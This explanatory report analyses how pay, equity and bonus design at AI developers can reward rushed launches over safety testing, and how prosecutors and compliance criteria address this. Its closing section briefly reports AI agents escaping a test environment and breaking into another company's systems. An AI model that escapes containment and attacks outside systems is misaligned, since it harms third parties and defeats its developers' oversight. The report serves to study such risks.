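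It is unclear how much the pay measures helped in 2020. In its announcement, the Department of Justice credited changes in management and the board, a stronger compliance program and work to compensate customers. It did not mention recovered pay, though its list was not exhaustive. The fine credit did not yet exist, and the Pilot Program would not have covered the case anyway, because two U.S. Attorney's Offices, not the Criminal Division, handled the criminal matter.

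### What prosecutors could request from an AI developer

The ECCP includes a question about how companies enforce accountability for their use of AI, but it has no pay questions specific to AI developers. The requests below are inferred from its general questions and the Wells Fargo case, not taken from a Justice Department list. Prosecutors would make them when investigating a possible crime, such as the false report at the invented Company A.

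- **Launch targets:** bonus plans and scorecards that reward a release date, along with schedules showing how much time the company allowed for safety tests. Prosecutors could check whether staff could meet the date without skipping or falsifying tests.
- **Release-decision records:** the test results that decision-makers saw, the objections they heard and the names of those who approved the release. The AI compliance memorandum makes leaders' grasp of AI risks relevant to charging, as Smalley reports.
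- **Reviews of staff who delayed a release:** their ratings, raises, equity grants and promotions before and after the delay. If an engineer at the hypothetical Company A reported the failed tests and then received a poor rating, prosecutors would want to know who wrote the review and why.
- **Exceptions granted under deadline:** each test that the company shortened or waived, who requested the exception and who approved it.
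- **Pay of safety staff and outside testers:** who sets the bonuses of employees who can block a release, and whether outside testers earn more if it goes ahead. The ECCP includes questions about the incentives of third parties as well as employees.

These records would be more useful if prosecutors compared them. A single waived test may have a good technical explanation, but if the company granted most of its waivers in the last two weeks before launches, prosecutors would have reason to ask whether it granted them to meet deadlines, much as the January figures pointed to the targets at Wells Fargo. Similarly, a pattern of poor reviews for engineers who delayed launches would be harder to explain than a single poor review.

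AI developers pay largely in equity, and an early release can raise its value. Pay could therefore have encouraged the misconduct even if the bonus plan had no launch target, so prosecutors would also need to know how many shares each person who approved the release held at the time.

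## What pay rewards at AI developers

An examiner can find out what a pay system rewards by taking one decision, such as whether to launch a product before its safety tests finish, and working out how each choice would change the decision-maker's pay. To do this, the examiner needs to know how much of that pay is equity, when the equity vests, when the decision-maker can sell it and what determines their bonus.

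Companies listed on a US stock exchange publicly describe their top executives' pay in a proxy statement, which they send to shareholders before the annual meeting. A company preparing to list gives similar information in a public registration statement. Both documents cover the pay of only a handful of people, so much less is known about the pay of researchers and of managers who approve releases.

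### How much of the pay is equity

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, received $18 million for 2025, mostly in stock and options, according to KSL's *Anthropic's Amodei made $18 million last year*, a Reuters report on the company's draft prospectus. His salary was $654,167, less than 4% of the total, according to the October 26, 2026 registration statement cited in Gerut (2026), *Anthropic’s 7 cofounders are splitting $200 billion almost evenly*. The company raised his salary to $1.4 million in July.

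His existing shares matter far more than either figure. Each of Anthropic's seven co-founders holds between 231 million and 244 million shares. At $70 a share, the low end of the price range that Anthropic proposed in November, the smallest of these stakes would be worth about $16 billion. A 5% rise in the share price would add about $800 million to it.

The co-founders have pledged to give away 80% of their stock, though the pledges are not legally binding. A founder who honored the pledge would keep about $160 million of that $800 million. Founders may also care how much they can donate, so the pledge probably weakens the incentive without removing it.

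Other employees also hold a lot of stock. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees reportedly held $232 billion of equity after the company listed in November (Compton, 2026, *Anthropic IPO turns thousands of tech workers into overnight millionaires, reports say*). That averages about $44 million each, though a typical employee may have much less if early employees hold most of it. By comparison, Fortune (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was offering staff software engineers base salaries of $320,000 to $405,000.

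The listed companies also pay their leaders mainly in shares. Alphabet (2026), Google's parent company, set a 2025 pay target of $39 million for Philipp Schindler, Google's chief business officer, of which $38 million was equity, according to its proxy statement. Meta's *2026 Proxy Statement* (2026) lists a salary of about $1 million, a bonus of $2.3 million and shares initially valued at $22 million for chief product officer Christopher Cox. Equity made up about 87% of the total.

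Neither filing gives the pay of the head of the company's main AI lab. Alphabet discloses what it pays its chief legal officer, but not what it pays Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind. OpenAI has published no comparable pay tables because it is still private and filed its listing papers confidentially.

### When employees can sell

Most of these shares vest over time. Meta's 2025 grants vest quarterly over four years, and Alphabet's ordinary stock units vest quarterly over three. Anthropic gave the Amodeis restricted stock units, which are promises of future shares. The units began paying out only once the company was public, in quarterly installments that require the Amodeis to stay. These terms reward staying at the company, so an executive who hid failed tests would receive shares on the same dates as a careful one, unless the company had the power to cancel them and used it.

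Executives with units that depend on the listing also have a reason to avoid anything that might delay it, including disclosing a serious safety problem. There is no evidence that this incentive affected a decision at Anthropic, but an examiner should look for terms of this kind.

Employees of private companies can sometimes sell their shares before the company goes public. In October 2025, about 600 OpenAI employees sold $6.6 billion of shares, according to 36氪's *还没IPO，OpenAI 600名员工已套现66亿美元* (2026). About 75 of them sold the maximum of $30 million each, and the rest sold an average of $8.3 million. The report attributes the sale partly to competition for staff, since rivals such as Meta were offering some researchers pay packages of more than $100 million.

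OpenAI required sellers to have held their shares for two years, counted from when they obtained them. This was a weak safeguard against rushed launches, because someone who had held shares since 2023 could sell them in October 2025 even if they had approved a risky launch the month before.

OpenAI arranged another sale in 2026, this time buying about $7 billion of shares itself from current and former employees, as reported in 金融界's *传OpenAI回购70亿美元员工持股为潜在IPO做准备 估值维持8520亿美元* (2026). The price valued the company at $852 billion, up from $500 billion at the October sale. Before that purchase, staff at OpenAI and Anthropic had together sold about $14 billion of shares by June 2026, according to Wilson's *AI liquidity* (2026).

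Anthropic's listing gave its staff another chance to sell shares. The company's amended filing of November 10 allowed employees, former employees, consultants, and non-founder directors and officers to sell up to 316 million shares from the first trading day, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Outlines Early Resale Dates as Selby Warns on AI Market* (2026). The filing capped these early sales at 10% of the group's restricted holdings. More shares could be sold from four later dates, the last of them 76 days after the prospectus.

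### What the bonuses measure

The pay rules described in Alphabet's and Meta's proxy statements do not use release dates or safety test results as formal measures of executive pay. Reports on Anthropic's filing do not mention such measures, and OpenAI has disclosed nothing official about whether it uses them. This evidence does not support the assumption that these companies pay bonuses for shipping quickly.

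Meta comes closest to mentioning launches. The board committee that sets its executives' bonuses had four priorities for 2025: "Build awesome things", make the business successful, make progress on societal issues related to the business, and tell the company's story. It gave them no weights or numerical targets. When it set the payout at 115% of target, it considered revenue growth, user numbers, progress in launching wearable devices and the creation of Meta's new AI lab.

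This shows that launches influenced the committee, but not that launching earlier would have raised anyone's payout. Safety could have counted under the priority on societal issues, though the committee did not cite it among its reasons for the payout. Meta also gave each participating executive the same company-wide percentage, with no adjustment for individual performance, so the formula could not reward an executive for stopping an unsafe release or penalize one for hiding a failed test.

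The committee's judgment also affected Cox's pay less than the share price did. Paying 115% instead of 100% added about $300,000 to his bonus, while a 5% rise in Meta's shares would have added $1.1 million to the value of his 2025 share grant alone.

Alphabet stopped paying cash bonuses to its senior vice presidents in 2025 and moved each executive's $2 million bonus target into performance stock units, which pay out based on how Alphabet's three-year shareholder returns compare with those of other large US companies. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has a $2 million salary and no annual bonus, according to Alphabet's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026). His 2026 award also ties part of his pay to a single AI business, Alphabet's driverless-car company Waymo. It includes units with a target value of about $130 million that depend on growth in Waymo's value, not on its safety record.

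Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, takes a $1 salary and no bonus. A rule tying part of each bonus to compliance would therefore not affect either chief executive's pay. To affect it, a company would have to attach conditions to equity, and Zuckerberg received no new equity in 2025.

In March 2026 Meta offered several top executives stock options for the first time since it listed in 2012. Bloomberg's *Meta Offers Top Execs Stock Options for First Time Since IPO* (2026) describes the awards as an effort to retain the executives during the AI race. The options give them the right to buy shares at fixed prices ranging from $1,116.08 to $3,727.12, according to Chen and Yu, in *Meta’s New Executive Pay Plan Ties Nearly $1 Billion to Stock Performance*. Fortune (2026) calculated that Meta's shares would have had to rise 66% from their late-April price of $671.34 to reach the lowest of these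 prices.

Microsoft is an exception to the general silence, because it links part of its senior leaders' pay to security.

### How rewarding speed can weaken safety

*Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), by Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom, explains the underlying problem with an economic model of an employee who divides effort between tasks. In one example, a teacher paid for students' test scores may spend less time encouraging curiosity and creative thinking because the tests do not measure them.

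In the case of a product launch, the tasks could be speed and safety. The employer cannot see how much effort the employee puts into each. It sees only imperfect measures, x₁ for speed and x₂ for safety, each equal to the effort plus some random error. It then pays:

pay = s + b₁x₁ + b₂x₂

Here s is a fixed salary, and b₁ and b₂ are the rewards for each unit of measured speed and safety. The employee adds effort to a task until the reward for a little more equals its cost in time and strain. If e₁ and e₂ are the efforts on speed and safety, and C is the total cost of that effort to the employee, then:

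b₁ = ∂C/∂e₁ and b₂ = ∂C/∂e₂

Each expression on the right is the cost of slightly more effort on one task with effort on the other held fixed. The tasks compete if working harder on one raises the cost of working on the other, as when both need the same engineers before the same deadline.

A simple cost formula shows the effect. Let d₁ and d₂ be the employee's effort on speed and safety above or below what they would choose on a fixed salary. Let c, a number between 0 and 1, measure how strongly the tasks compete. If C = ½d₁² + ½d₂² + c·d₁d₂, the employee chooses:

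d₁ = (b₁ − c·b₂) / (1 − c²)

d₂ = (b₂ − c·b₁) / (1 − c²)

Suppose c is 0.5, the reward for speed is 3 and there is no reward for safety. Effort on speed rises by 4, and effort on safety falls by 2. Safety effort falls even though the employer has not penalized it, because rewarding speed makes it harder to spare time for safety. To prevent the fall, the reward for safety must be at least c times the reward for speed, or 1.5 in this case.

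Often the employer cannot measure safety well enough to reward it. It can then protect safety only by weakening the reward for speed. Under this cost formula, the best reward for speed is:

b₁ = (B₁ − c·B₂) / (1 + rσ²(1 − c²))

B₁ and B₂ are the values to the company of a little more effort on speed and on safety. The denominator reflects the employee's dislike of risk, r, and the random error in the speed measure, σ². The more valuable safety is, the smaller the reward for speed should be. With c at 0.5, the best reward falls to zero once effort on safety is worth twice as much as effort on speed, and a plain salary then works better than any launch bonus.

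The result assumes that the tasks compete. Better automated testing might make a launch both faster and safer, in which case rewarding speed could also improve safety. B₂ includes only safety's value to the company, so if an accident would mainly hurt other people, even the best contract for the company would give safety too little weight.

Holmström and Milgrom also suggested a remedy, assigning hard-to-measure and easy-to-measure tasks to different people. An AI developer could pay its safety testers a fixed salary and make someone else responsible for the launch date. But a tester who also receives company shares still gains if the launch raises the shares' value, so the separation is incomplete at a company that grants equity widely.

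### Equity against the bonus at Company A

Suppose Company A ties 20% of its head of product's $500,000 bonus, or $100,000, to compliance. The head of product also owns $16 million of the company's shares. If skipping tests allows an early launch that raises the company's value by 5%, those shares gain $800,000. Even if the head of product loses the whole compliance portion of the bonus, they are $700,000 better off.

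The shares would need to rise by only 0.625% to outweigh the compliance part of the bonus, and by a little over 3% to outweigh the entire bonus. If the same effort could earn either sum, then under the model, with c at 0.5, the compliance part would need to be roughly $400,000, or 80% of the target bonus. That would help only if the compliance measure reflected real safety work, which Wells Fargo's measure of account quality shows is hard to achieve.

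The 5% figure is an assumption. Launching a month early may add little lasting value if the company would have won the same customers a month later, but much more if a competitor would otherwise have reached them first. An examiner could ask for the company's own forecasts of what a delay would cost, since the people deciding on the launch probably saw them.

The effect of equity also depends on what the holder can decide. An engineer with $2 million of shares at the hypothetical Company A would gain $100,000 from the same 5% rise, but may have no say in the launch date. The incentive is strongest for the few people who can approve a release or change what they report about it, so an examiner should look at their holdings first.

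### Does equity make leaders more careful?

Large shareholdings plausibly make executives more cautious. A disaster would lower the share price, and an executive whose shares take years to vest would probably still hold many of them when it happened. Alphabet makes this argument in its proxy statement, which describes its executives as "motivated to carefully assess risks to the company to protect their compensation". Alphabet and Meta both forbid executives from using trades to protect themselves against a fall in the share price (hedging).

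Equity has some advantages over a bonus here. The head of product at the invented Company A can lose at most $500,000 through the bonus, while a collapse in the share price could cost them up to $16 million. Equity also creates this exposure without anyone having to design a safety measure. An executive with most of their wealth in one company may be more cautious than outside shareholders, who can spread their money across many companies.

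How cautious equity makes an executive depends on how likely a disaster is. Suppose launching early at the hypothetical Company A adds some chance of an accident that would cut the share price by 60%, costing the head of product $9.6 million. If there is no accident, the shares gain 5%. The table shows the added chance above which the head of product would lose money on average by launching early. It ignores taxes and assumes all the unvested shares eventually vest.

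| Situation at the invented Company A | Added chance of disaster at which an early launch stops paying | The same, if launching early also costs the $100,000 compliance share |
|---|---|---|
| Head of product keeps all shares, and a disaster cuts their value by 60% | 7.7% | 6.7% |
| Head of product keeps all shares, and a disaster makes them worthless | 4.8% | 4.2% |
| Head of product sells the vested half after the launch but before the disaster, which cuts the value of the rest by 60% | 15.4% | 13.5% |

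Equity discourages the most reckless launches in this example. An executive who expected a 20% chance of disaster would lose money on average by launching in every case. But a 3% chance would not deter a launch, even if the disaster would make the shares worthless. An executive who disliked large losses would be more careful than these averages suggest, and one who underestimated the danger would be less careful. The compliance share has only a small effect.

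**Limited personal loss.** Shares cannot fall below zero, so the head of product can lose at most $16 million, however much damage the product does. Options limit the loss further. Meta's new options pay nothing unless its shares rise above $1,116.08, so holders lose no more on them if the price falls by half than if it stays flat. They therefore have more to gain from a big success than to lose from a failure. Meta's executives also hold ordinary shares and stock units, which do lose value when the price falls, so the options weaken but do not defeat the argument that equity restrains executives.

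**Early sales.** If the head of product at the hypothetical Company A sells the vested half of their shares, they can still expect to gain financially from an early launch at up to twice the chance of disaster. The OpenAI sales show that employees at a real developer can sell large holdings before the company lists, and someone who has already sold $30 million of shares will stay rich even if the rest become worthless.

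Minimum stock ownership rules do little to prevent this at the listed companies. Meta's executives must eventually own 24,400 shares or $4 million of stock, whichever is less, and Alphabet's senior vice presidents must own $7.5 million. Cox's 2025 grant alone was worth more than five times Meta's minimum, and Schindler's was worth about five times Alphabet's minimum.

Some employees choose to wait before selling their shares. In an earlier sale in 2026, Anthropic staff sold less than the $5 billion to $6 billion that investors had reportedly wanted to buy, 金融界 notes, possibly because employees expected a better price after the listing. But shares in the AI chipmaker Cerebras fell sharply in the six months after it listed, hurting employees who had kept theirs, according to Pau's *Cerebras’ Lockups Hold a Lesson for Anthropic Employees*. Such losses give staff at other companies a reason to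 sell as soon as they can.

**Harm to outsiders** is the hardest problem for the argument that equity restrains risk, because it remains even if executives never sell a share. Suppose the hypothetical Company A is worth $1 billion and an early launch adds a 5% chance of an accident that would cost the public $2 billion. If the company's value again rises 5% without an accident and falls 60% with one, shareholders gain $17.5 million on average and the head of product gains $280,000, while the public loses $100 million. The company could not pay for all the damage even if a court ordered it to, because $2 billion is more than the company is worth.

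Alphabet and Meta both reviewed their pay programs and concluded that the programs do not create risks "reasonably likely to have a material adverse effect on the company". A program could meet that standard and still encourage decisions that mainly endanger other people.

Anthropic's legal structure addresses outsiders' interests more directly. As a public benefit corporation, the company must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose, according to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A trust whose trustees have no financial stake in the company can elect a majority of its board. This resembles Holmström and Milgrom's advice to separate tasks, since it gives people who do not profit from a launch some power over those who do. But the trustees do not approve each release, and executives still gain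 when the company's shares rise.

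## Writing compliance criteria into bonuses and promotion

A company whose pay rewards early launches can change its pay rules. The U.S. Department of Justice suggested three kinds of compliance criteria for companies bound by the first part of the Pilot Program:

- a ban on bonuses for employees who do not meet compliance requirements
- discipline for employees who break the law, and for supervisors who knew of the misconduct or were willfully blind to it
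- rewards for employees who show full commitment to compliance.

Companies did not have to adopt all three, and prosecutors could agree to other criteria. Prosecutors also had to consider the company's existing pay structure and any foreign or domestic law that limited what it could change. The department set no minimum amount of pay that had to be tied to compliance, so the strength of the criteria depended on what prosecutors negotiated and what the company then wrote into its bonus plan.

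### What companies promised

The promise to tie pay to compliance could be general. In its 2024 *Deferred Prosecution Agreement* with the U.S. Department of Justice over bribes in South Africa and Indonesia, SAP promised "clear mechanisms to incentivize behavior" that complies with anti-corruption laws, its own compliance policies and its code of conduct. The mechanisms had to cover all directors, officers and employees and include compliance criteria in pay and bonuses. The pay clause does not specify how much of a bonus should depend on compliance or what happens to someone who fails to meet the criteria.

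Two years later, in November 2025, the telecom company TIGO Guatemala, which had bribed legislators, made a promise in almost the same words in its deferred prosecution agreement (DPA) with the Department of Justice. Its pay clause adds the qualification "subject to local labor laws".

Each company's promises relate to the laws it broke. SAP's and TIGO Guatemala's concern corruption, while Danske Bank's concern money laundering and bank fraud. If the invented Company A settled a case over its false report to a government customer, its agreement would probably focus on fraud. Releasing a poorly tested product might not breach that agreement if the company told customers the truth about the tests. But SAP's clause also covers its own policies, so an AI developer could bring safety testing within a similar clause by making its testing rules part of its code of conduct.

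Before it settled, SAP had already stopped paying sales commissions to outside agents anywhere in the world and banned all sales commissions on public-sector contracts in high-risk markets. Prosecutors counted both changes as remediation. The changes also removed the payment that gave people a reason to offer bribes, which adding a compliance score does not do.

### Reporting to prosecutors

To meet the program's annual reporting requirement, SAP had 60 days to send prosecutors a plan for its first review and a year to deliver the first report. It then had to deliver at least two more, the last due 30 days before its three-year agreement ended. Each review had to include testing of the compliance program, so a new bonus plan alone would not satisfy prosecutors. If SAP knowingly broke its promises, prosecutors could extend the agreement by up to a year or go ahead with the prosecution.

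Danske Bank's plea agreement also requires its chief executive and chief compliance officer to certify that the bank's compliance programs are "reasonably and effectively designed" to prevent violations and that its reports to prosecutors were true. The certificate counts as a statement to the federal government, so knowingly lying in it would be a crime.

All three companies' reports are confidential. According to the agreements, publishing the reports could discourage cooperation and reveal sensitive business information. Those concerns are reasonable, but outsiders therefore can't learn how much pay each company put at risk or whether anyone lost a bonus.

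### Danske Bank's pass-fail rule

Danske's plea is more specific about bonuses than the later agreements. The bank's Estonian branch earned more than half of its profits from customers who lived outside Estonia, many of them in Russia, and gave them very little scrutiny. Danske misled US banks about its controls and moved about $160 billion for these customers through US accounts between 2007 and 2016, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Statement of Facts*. In December 2022 it pleaded guilty to conspiracy to commit bank fraud and agreed to surrender about $2.06 billion, the department announced.

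The bank promised to score each executive on what they had done to keep their part of the business within the law. An executive with a failing score would receive no bonus that year, however good their financial results. The bank also had to be able to discipline executives if their conduct after the plea later turned out to have contributed to a compliance failure.

The law firm Arnold & Porter (2023) called the settlement the first of its kind, though the Criminal Division had made looser demands of some companies before.

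The rule makes business executives responsible for compliance, rather than leaving it to the compliance department. However, the plea does not define a failing score, and the Estonian branch's history shows how easily a bank could get the score wrong. In 2007 Estonia's financial regulator found that the branch's written policies mostly complied with the law but the branch followed them only "formally". In November 2013 an internal review praised the "excellent compliance processes" of the business with foreign customers.

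The next month a senior employee at the branch warned that these customers were using shell companies and false documents. The bank's own audit team then took only a few days to confirm that some customer files were false or inadequate. Branch employees had carried out almost all of the earlier internal audits, which had found no such problems.

Under a compliance score based on written policies, the 2013 review or the branch's own audits, the branch's managers would therefore have passed and received full bonuses. To score an executive accurately, a company needs evidence from people who do not work for that executive.

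### What the sixteen companies changed

The Department of Justice has described the results at only a few of the sixteen companies that agreed to add compliance criteria, and it did not name those few. One had to consider in its annual reviews whether employees followed compliance standards and reported misconduct. After it made this change and ran a company-wide campaign about it, employees reported more potential problems internally.

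More reports could mean that employees had become more willing to speak up, or that there was more misconduct to report. The first explanation seems more likely, but the company started the campaign at about the same time, so the new reviews may not have caused the change. The department was also assessing its own program and gave no figures.

Another company now requires managers to rate every employee on how they achieved their goals as well as what they achieved. The ratings affect pay and promotion. A salesperson who wins business by misleading customers could therefore lose pay or a promotion, but only if the manager knows about it and is willing to give a low rating.

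One company changed its incentive pay voluntarily, before any corporate resolution. It removed measures of contract wins from its sales team's bonuses and tied incentive pay to completing ethics training and taking part in an annual integrity review.

Removing contract wins is probably the more important of these changes. In Holmström and Milgrom's model, a company that cannot measure careful work well should weaken the reward for work that competes with careful work. An AI developer could do this by taking launch dates out of its bonus plan. But staff would then have less reason to work hard on an ordinary, safe launch, and a company in a close race might not accept that.

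### Three ways to score the same bonus

A company that keeps its launch targets has to decide how the compliance score will affect the bonus. Suppose the head of product at the invented Company A has a target bonus of $500,000 and scores 130% on launches and zero on compliance. The company could choose among three designs:

- With a 20% weighting, launches determine 80% of the bonus and compliance determines the rest. The payment is $500,000 × (0.8 × 1.3 + 0.2 × 0) = $520,000.
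- With a modifier, the company calculates the bonus from launches and then multiplies it by a compliance factor, which is one half for the worst score. The payment is $500,000 × 1.3 × 0.5 = $325,000.
- With a pass-fail condition like Danske's, an executive who fails on compliance gets nothing.

| Design at the invented Company A | Bonus with full compliance | Bonus with zero compliance | Cost of failing |
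|---|---|---|---|
| 20% weighting | $620,000 | $520,000 | $100,000 |
| Modifier of one half | $650,000 | $325,000 | $325,000 |
| Pass-fail condition | $650,000 | $0 | $650,000 |

Under the 20% weighting, the head of product at the hypothetical company fails completely on compliance and still receives more than the target bonus. A colleague who scored 100% on both measures would receive $20,000 less. At a launch score of 130%, compliance would need to count for at least 23% of the bonus to keep the payment from exceeding the target, and for 50% to have the same effect as the modifier.

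A weighting is still useful when the compliance score is unreliable, because a scoring mistake costs the employee relatively little. If an honest head of product had a 5% chance of wrongly receiving a zero, they would lose an average of $5,000 under the weighting, $16,250 under the modifier and $32,500 under the pass-fail condition. A small weighting may suit measures that involve a lot of judgment, such as how well a manager encourages staff to raise concerns.

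With the modifier, the penalty grows with the launch bonus, so an executive who earned more by breaking the rules also loses more. The company could also vary the penalty with the seriousness of the failure, using a factor of 0.9 for late paperwork and 0.5 for repeated breaches of testing rules. The main risk is that the committee setting the factor gets used to choosing 1 for everyone.

Of the three designs, only the pass-fail condition prevents an executive from making up for a serious violation with good results. But a manager may hesitate to fail an executive who would lose $650,000, especially if the evidence is incomplete. The condition also gives executives no reason to do better than a bare pass, and anyone who has already made a serious mistake has a strong reason to hide it.

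Combining a ban on bonuses for the worst misconduct with a modifier would probably work best. The invented Company A could pay no bonus to anyone who falsified a test result or knowingly overrode a decision to stop a release, and use the modifier to reduce bonuses for less serious failures. The modifier could also rise to 1.1 for someone who found and reported a serious problem, which would add $65,000 to a $650,000 bonus. The plan would then include both the penalties and the rewards that the Justice Department suggested.

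Even if the head of product lost the whole $650,000, that would be less than the $800,000 gain from launching early in the earlier example. This hypothetical company would therefore also need to apply the same conditions to new equity grants.

### Microsoft's link between security and pay

Microsoft has tied part of its senior leaders' annual bonuses to security, which resembles AI safety in that a leader can neglect it for a long time before anything goes wrong. For the fiscal year that began in July 2024, half of the cash bonus of Judson Althoff, a senior executive in its sales business, depended on revenue and operating income. The other half depended on goals for security, for culture, and for products, customers and stakeholders. These details come from *Judson Althoff*, a summary of his pay on the financial-data site Fintool.

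Althoff's target bonus was about $2.5 million. The financial half paid 117% of its target and the operational half paid almost 157%, for a total of about $3.4 million. The operational figure combines security with the other two areas, so it does not show how well he did on security.

Microsoft's design is also a form of weighting, with the same weakness as the 20% weighting at the invented Company A. If the three operational areas counted equally, security would determine about a sixth of the target bonus, or $414,000. Althoff's maximum bonus was twice the target. If that limit also applied to each area separately, an executive with a zero for security and top scores in the other two would still receive 133% of the target for the operational half. The formula alone would not prevent this, though Microsoft may well use judgment to do so.

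Business results still appear to drive changes in the pay of Microsoft's chief executive. Satya Nadella's pay fell to $90.6 million in 2026 because of weaker revenue from Xbox, its video game business, according to Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft says Stripe’s Collison brings ‘deep expertise in technology’*. Microsoft may still have considered security when it set his bonus.

### How compliance criteria go wrong

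Bonus criteria based on the number of incidents can reward people for not reporting them. If a company deducted $10,000 from a manager's bonus for each safety incident, a manager who recorded five incidents would lose $50,000, while one who hid all five would lose nothing and appear safer. The problem gets worse if the whole team shares the penalty, because colleagues then have a reason to discourage anyone from reporting.

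Counts of suspicious accounts can be misleading. In 2014 Estonia's regulator found that Danske's Estonian branch had asked some customers to close their accounts when it should have closed the accounts itself and reported them. A bonus for having few suspicious accounts would have rewarded this behavior.

Companies can also choose measures that are easy to meet but reveal little about conduct. The head of product at the hypothetical Company A could finish every ethics course and still hide the failed tests. SAP promised to measure what employees remembered from training and whether the training worked, which is better than counting attendance. But people who break a rule often know the rule. Training makes sense as a minimum requirement for a bonus, but a company should not pay much extra for it.

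A third problem arises when nearly everyone receives the top score. The $100,000 compliance portion of the hypothetical bonus then becomes extra salary, because employees receive it whatever they do. Most employees at a well-run company should pass a basic compliance test, so high scores are not always a bad sign, but people with proven violations should not receive them.

Managers have reasons to score generously. A low score can cause an argument, drive away a valuable employee or create evidence that lawyers could use against the company. This pressure may be strong at an AI developer competing for scarce researchers. It would help if someone outside the employee's reporting line set the score, though that person would need enough contact with the team to know what had happened.

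### Measures for an AI release team

The measures below are proposals for the people who prepare and approve AI system releases. None comes from a Justice Department agreement, and no public record shows a developer using any of them in its bonus plan.

| Measure | What would earn credit | How a team could cheat | A possible safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalation | Reporting serious problems promptly to someone with power to delay the release | Sending many trivial reports, or describing serious problems vaguely | Auditors check how many of the problems they find the team had already reported |
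| Completed evaluations | Finishing every planned safety test before the release decision | Planning fewer or easier tests | Safety staff set the list in advance and record every change |
| Accurate reporting | Giving decision-makers and customers results that match the test records | Leaving out failed runs, or repeating a test until it passes | Auditors compare reports with the original logs |
| Honoring a stop decision | Holding the release until the person who stopped it agrees to proceed | Pressuring that person not to issue a formal stop | The company records warnings and objections as well as formal stops |

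Completed evaluations are the easiest of these to measure, but counting them would not have revealed the problem at the hypothetical Company A. Its team ran the tests, so it would have received the full bonus for completing them. Paying for passed tests would be worse, because the team could manipulate the results as Wells Fargo employees manipulated the measure of account quality.

A measure of accurate reporting addresses the actual misconduct in this example. Another advantage is that a team whose system fails half its tests can still score 100% if it reports every failure correctly. The measure requires complete logs that the release team cannot alter, and it would not detect tests too weak to reveal a danger.

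To score escalation, an AI developer should avoid rewarding either a high or a low number of reports. It could ask auditors to examine a sample of test records and list the serious problems they find. If they find 20 problems and the team had already reported 18 of them, the team scores 90%. Trivial reports do not raise this score, and hiding a problem lowers it if the auditors find that problem. But the auditors may miss the same problems as the team, and a small project may produce too few cases for a reliable percentage.

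A pass-fail condition works better for stop decisions, because it is usually clear whether a release went ahead despite a stop. The harder problem is that obeying a stop can reduce the launch part of the bonus. Suppose a stop at the hypothetical Company A delays the product and cuts the head of product's launch score from 130% to 80%. The table compares obeying the stop with ignoring it, assuming the company scores compliance at zero if it detects the violation.

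| Design at the invented Company A | Obeys the stop | Ignores it, undetected | Ignores it, detected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% weighting | $420,000 | $620,000 | $520,000 |
| Modifier of one half | $400,000 | $650,000 | $325,000 |
| Pass-fail condition | $400,000 | $650,000 | $0 |

With the 20% weighting, the head of product earns $100,000 more by ignoring the stop, even if the company is certain to find out. With the modifier, ignoring the stop still earns the executive more on average unless the chance of detection is at least 77%. The pass-fail condition lowers that threshold to about 38%. These calculations leave out the risk of dismissal or prosecution, which would deter many people, but they show that an executive can lose bonus money by doing the right thing.

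The company could fix much of this by not counting days lost to a stop decision against the launch target. The head of product would then get the same launch score for obeying a stop as for releasing on time, so ignoring the stop would not raise the bonus. This change may do more good than a larger compliance penalty, and it costs the company little unless stops are common.

If delays for safety never affect the bonus, a team may submit careless work and leave the safety staff to find the faults. The company could excuse the first delay but count later ones caused by faults the team had promised to fix. People will sometimes dispute who caused a delay, so someone other than the head of product should decide.

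The people who can stop a release should receive a fixed salary, like the safety testers, because paying them for each stop would reward unnecessary delays. Reviewers should later judge whether their decisions were reasonable given what they knew at the time.

### Promotion

Promotion may influence an ambitious employee more than a bonus does, because a senior role usually brings higher pay for years. If a promotion at the invented Company A brought an extra $1 million of equity a year, each year's equity would be worth ten times the $100,000 compliance portion of the head of product's bonus. An employee who expected early launches to lead to promotion would have little reason to worry about losing that $100,000.

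The company could refuse to promote anyone into a role with authority over releases if they had recently failed to report accurately or ignored a stop decision. It could also require the promotion committee to hear from safety staff who had worked with the candidate. These rules would affect both who makes future release decisions and how candidates behave before promotion.

Promotion decisions involve many factors, and a committee can describe almost any choice as a judgment about leadership. A company would therefore need to record how compliance affected each decision and compare the results over several years, particularly for engineers who had reported serious problems.

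## Recovering pay from employees

To recover pay from employees responsible for misconduct, a company must freeze what it still owes them, establish who is culpable, find a legal right to the money, choose a recovery method and keep records of the attempt. It should start before the settlement, because under the Pilot Program only companies that had already begun recovering pay could earn the fine credit.

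### Freezing payments

Investigations take months, and bonuses fall due and shares vest in the meantime. Suppose the $16 million of shares at the invented Company A vest in equal quarterly installments over four years, and two years have passed. The company can cancel the $8 million that hasn't vested, but it would have to claw back the rest. If vesting continues during a six-month investigation, the amount it can cancel falls to $6 million and the amount it would have to claw back rises to $10 million.

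The company can pause vesting only if the grant agreement allows it. Otherwise it must either dismiss the head of product on incomplete evidence or let the shares vest.

A hasty dismissal can be expensive in California, where many AI developers are based. In *Schachter v. Citigroup, Inc.* (2009), the Supreme Court of California quoted the state labor agency's view that an employee dismissed without valid cause may be entitled to at least a pro rata share of a promised bonus. If the hypothetical Company A dismissed its head of product at the end of November and could not prove cause, it might owe about $458,000 of the $500,000 bonus.

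A freeze should therefore be temporary, and the company should pay what it held back if the evidence clears the employee. The freeze should also exclude salary, because California employers must pay earned wages on time.

### Deciding who is culpable

The Pilot Program gave credit only for pay taken from wrongdoers and from supervisors who knew of the misconduct or were willfully blind to it. Pay taken from a colleague who knew but had no supervisory role did not qualify. If such an engineer at the hypothetical Company A had learned that the customer received false results and kept quiet, the company would have earned no credit for taking the engineer's bonus unless the engineer had helped prepare or send the results. The company could still discipline the engineer if its own rules required employees to report fraud.

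The company needs separate evidence for each person. For a supervisor, the important evidence concerns what they knew, when they knew it, and whether they tried to avoid learning more. An executive who never opened a long test report may only have been careless, but one who replied "don't send me the failures in writing" would have much more trouble claiming ignorance.

### When an AI agent did the act

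Deciding who is culpable is harder if no employee carried out the harmful act. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents got out of a test environment and broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. OpenAI later described the incident as evidence that agents can "take dangerous actions that no human directed", according to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident*.

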